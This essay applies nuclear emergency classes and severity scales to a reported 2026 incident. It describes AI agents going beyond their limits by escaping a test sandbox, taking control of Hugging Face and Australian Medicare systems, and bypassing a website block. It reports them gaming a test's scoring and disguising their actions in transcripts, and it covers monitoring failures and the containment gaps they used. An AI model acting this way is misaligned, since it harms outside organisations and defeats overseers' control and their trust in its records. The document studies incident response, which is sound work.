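| 26 August | OpenAI and METR publish their reports | The public, apart from what OpenAI redacted |

Hugging Face could see the damage but could not switch the agents off, and OpenAI, which could have done so, had not noticed the damage. A reactor operator can declare an emergency class in minutes partly because its instruments and controls are in the same room.

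On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later it got in touch again about some Hugging Face credentials that OpenAI's agents had collected. OpenAI found out that it was responsible when it learned that Hugging Face had already revoked those credentials, according to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*.

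METR found that the attack wound down after many of the agents' runs stopped on 12 July, for reasons it could not establish. No emergency decision by OpenAI ended it. OpenAI began stopping the test a week later and had blocked it completely by 20 July. By 23 July it had reported shutting down all work with the main model's family, and on 25 July it stopped all training and use of that model. On 29 July it found another version still running. On 18 August it announced that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, as Axios (2026) reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*.

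### The warnings before July

OpenAI had several chances to act earlier. Its agents began leaving messages for one another on 12 May, using an internal service meant to supply them with software. Around 26 May, an internal team saw that an agent was using this message board and that agents were reaching the internet without permission.

On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm about activity inside the research network. Staff traced it to the security test and learned that agents were using the software service to communicate and reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop.

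The service failed late on 4 July under the load from the agents. The next day staff discovered that agents had gained administrator control of it. They took it offline, rebuilt it and closed the flaws they had found, and testing resumed on 7 July. Just after midnight UTC on 8 July, agents were back on the internet. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summed this up as OpenAI missing some signs and failing to act on others. Emergency action levels are meant to prevent the second of these failures.

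### Three possible action levels

The table gives three action levels that a developer could have written before the test, with names adapted from the nuclear classes. "First met" is when the condition first became true, whether or not anyone knew.

| Class | Action level | First met | First seen by OpenAI staff | What it would start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | An agent leaves messages for agents in runs that should be separate | 12 May | About 26 May | Call in security and research staff, save the records, stop the runs concerned |
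| Containment emergency | An agent under test connects to an outside computer that the test does not authorise | 26 May | About 26 May | Stop every run of the test, cut network access, warn the computer's owner within an hour |
| General emergency | An agent under test takes control of an outside computer without permission | 9 July | After 19 July | Stop all use of the model, warn everyone who may be affected, notify the government |

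The containment emergency is the most useful of the three. OpenAI could have declared it about six weeks before the attack, on evidence its staff had already seen, and again on 27 June. With a written rule, the on-call staff that day would not have had to decide whether the activity was serious enough to stop a test.

The general emergency would have come too late unless OpenAI had also had better monitoring. The condition for declaring it was met at 08:30 UTC on 9 July, when an agent ran commands in an application belonging to a customer of the cloud company Modal. That was 44 hours before confidential data was first taken from Hugging Face's servers. But nobody at OpenAI seems to have noticed, so nobody could have declared an emergency.

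Stopping the test in May might not have prevented the attack in July, because the agents later found new flaws to exploit. But it might still have helped by keeping some experience with the message board and internet access out of the main model's training. OpenAI says it trained that model while both were available, and agents running the model created a new board on 8 July.

The events of 5 to 8 July are a reason to write rules for ending an emergency class as well. OpenAI stopped the agents on 5 July, but the leaders responsible for incident response had not understood why the message board mattered. A reasonable rule would prevent testing from restarting until staff have explained how the agents got out and someone outside the team has tried to repeat the escape.

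All three action levels benefit from hindsight. The alert benefits most, since few people in May would have picked stray messages between agents as a warning sign. The containment emergency benefits less, because keeping agents off the internet was one of the main purposes of the sandbox. Small changes in wording also matter. If the general emergency had covered any use of another person's credentials, it would have been met on 13 May, when an agent used a Hugging Face key that someone had exposed online.

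False alarms are a more practical problem. When OpenAI later searched for similar events, it had to cover "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). If one run in a million left a stray message, a billion runs would produce 1,000 alerts. Software could automatically stop a single run with almost no loss, and call staff only for repeated or confirmed cases.

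### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

OpenAI has since adopted something close to an action level. Software now checks the reasoning and actions of agents in training and tests, and the most severe alerts page staff at any hour. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. This rightly puts the burden of proof on those who would let the activity continue.

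The events of 19 July illustrate how the rule could help. A monitoring tool raised an alarm at 12:03 UTC about agents inside OpenAI's systems, but staff didn't begin stopping the runs until 17:37, more than five and a half hours later. At 14:43, agents used stolen credentials to read 956 stored secrets, such as keys to other systems. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting a problem. If staff had been notified on that schedule and taken another 30 minutes to check the alarm, they would have paused the runs by about 13:03, before the agents read the secrets.

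OpenAI also claims that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the attack on Hugging Face. This is plausible because the agents reached the internet three days before the attack, but METR did not check the claim.

In August OpenAI was still developing a framework that would define several severity levels for misbehaviour by its models and set a response for each. If OpenAI finishes it, its staff will have most of an emergency classification scheme. The plan is weaker on warning outsiders. OpenAI intends to decide who coordinates notices to affected parties "where appropriate", but it has published no deadline, and the plan doesn't mention calling a government.

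### Grading the severity on three dates

The first grade below measures harm on the five-level MIT scale and is the highest level reached in any category. The second measures loss of control using the INES rules for defence in depth, which base the grade on the number of protections that still worked, up to a maximum of Level 3.

| As known on | Harm | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| 16 July | At least Level 2 | No grade possible |
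| 20 July | At least Level 2 | At least Level 2 |
| 26 August | Level 2 or 3 | Level 3 |

As of 16 July, nobody had been injured and no infrastructure had failed, so the harm grade depends mainly on cost. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes rebuilding servers, replacing credentials and hiring outside forensic specialists. This work probably cost more than $10,000, the threshold for Level 2. The company was still checking whether the agents had taken customer data, so a higher grade was possible.

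Nobody could grade loss of control, because Hugging Face did not know which model had powered the agents, and a criminal could have been directing them. If so, no developer's containment would have failed, and a scale that followed INES would have excluded the event as a malicious act.

By 20 July, OpenAI knew that its sandbox had probably failed and that its monitoring had missed the attack. Hugging Face's detection had worked. Together, these facts fit the INES description of Level 2, in which some safety provisions fail seriously while others still work. A rater outside the two companies could not have assigned this grade. That same day, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) still described an unnamed attacker.

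**26 August.** The evidence on harm was fairly reassuring by this point. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) reports that the agents had seen only five customer datasets, all apparently connected with the test they were trying to cheat. They had also copied four private code repositories. The two companies' combined losses are harder to establish. If they passed $1 million, which is quite possible given the size of the response, the grade is Level 3.

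The evidence on control had worsened. INES allows graders to add a level for a common cause or for poor procedures, and both seem to apply. The agents used the same software service to talk to one another and to reach the internet, and staff had let the test continue after the alarm in June. This raises the grade from Level 2 to Level 3.

The ceiling allows Level 3 only if the event could have been bad enough. The agents had administrator-level access to part of a platform from which many organisations download AI models. If they had tampered with those models, the damage might have passed $100 million, which is Level 4 for harm, or $10 billion, which is presumably Level 5. Under the INES rules, a worst case of Level 4 limits the control grade to Level 2, while Level 5 allows Level 3. People who disagree about which worst case applies would therefore differ by only one level on the control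 grade.

The attack on Hugging Face was over by 13 July, so the grades after that date changed because people learned more. Japan's move from Level 5 to Level 7 at Fukushima likewise came weeks after the largest releases. The intrusion into OpenAI's own systems on 19 July is a possible exception. OpenAI treats it as separate from the attack on Hugging Face, but some of the agents involved used keys and code left over from the earlier activity. A rater who counted both as one event would have to say it got worse between the first two dates.

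Some new information should not affect the grade. On 29 July Fortune (2026) reported that the agents had been looking for answers to the test in Hugging Face's datasets. METR later concluded that the agents were mainly trying to understand how the scoring worked. The motive matters a great deal for preventing another attack, but it doesn't change which systems failed or what data escaped.

One of the investigators wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that the attack was "a major warning shot". Level 2 or 3 for harm hardly reflects that, because most of the concern is about what similar agents might do next time. Level 3 for loss of control reflects it better, since it is the highest grade available.

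### Who would declare, and who would rate?

In July 2026 nobody outside OpenAI had a recognised duty to declare an emergency over the agents or to rate the event afterwards. Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement, but the police could not have stopped agents whose owner was unknown. Schneier says the attack would have been an international crisis if the model had come from a Chinese company, and for at least four days nobody investigating the attack could have ruled out that it had.

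OpenAI had the best evidence for rating the event, but it also had the strongest interest in a low rating. Its staff knew in July about the earlier warnings and the compromised service, so they could probably have rated the event Level 3 for loss of control weeks before anyone outside the company could.

METR would have been more independent, but it relied on OpenAI for access. OpenAI limited METR's investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July and could redact non-public information. METR says the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions except where it notes otherwise. It took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. The date limit matters more here, because a rating based only on METR's work would leave out the warnings in May, which are known only from OpenAI's own account. METR did not see that account before publication.

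The agents had also tampered with some of the evidence. METR found that about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated had places where an agent disguised what it was doing, though all the cases it saw were small. Anyone who rates AI events will need records that the agents can't alter because agents, unlike a damaged reactor, may try to falsify the evidence.

METR accepts that a full investigation of an incident like this could take weeks or months, but suggests that a narrower one could establish the basic facts sooner, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Graders could then give a provisional rating after the narrower investigation and a final one after the full investigation.

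### The Medicare portal, which nobody was watching

An earlier intrusion went unnoticed for almost two months. On 18 June 2026, an experimental OpenAI model was researching public spending on medicines when an Australian government website blocked its access to some information. The site publishes statistics about Medicare, the country's public health insurance. The model got around the block and retrieved files that were not public. OpenAI has found no evidence that the model saw patient records.

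OpenAI discovered the intrusion only because the Hugging Face attack led it to review old runs. Its security team had recorded the event by 12 August. On 10 September, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the site, at an address for tip-offs from the public. Staff there saw the email almost 36 hours later, and the prime minister's office did not hear about the intrusion for nine days, as Information Age found from documents released to parliament.

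The action level for a general emergency would have covered this event, since the agent took control of part of an outside system. But it would have made no difference in June, because no one had noticed the intrusion, so no one could have declared a class. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the government's systems had missed it too, and that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said an investigation would examine why. The hole at Davis-Besse also went without a class because no one had noticed it, although there the danger had ended by the time workers found it.

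The danger at the Medicare site had not ended, because someone else could still use the flaw. OpenAI said it spent the time between discovery and notification "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*. Even then its facts were incomplete. OpenAI wrote in its September email that there was no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, but later said the model had retrieved some, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026).

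The harm was small, so Level 1 or 2 seems about right. Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor" in Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. OpenAI should have sent a warning before it had the full facts, even though a rating could have waited for them. Services Australia confirmed the flaw four days after reading OpenAI's email, so even a message as short as a nuclear operator's first alert, sent on 12 August, could probably have led it to the flaw a month earlier.
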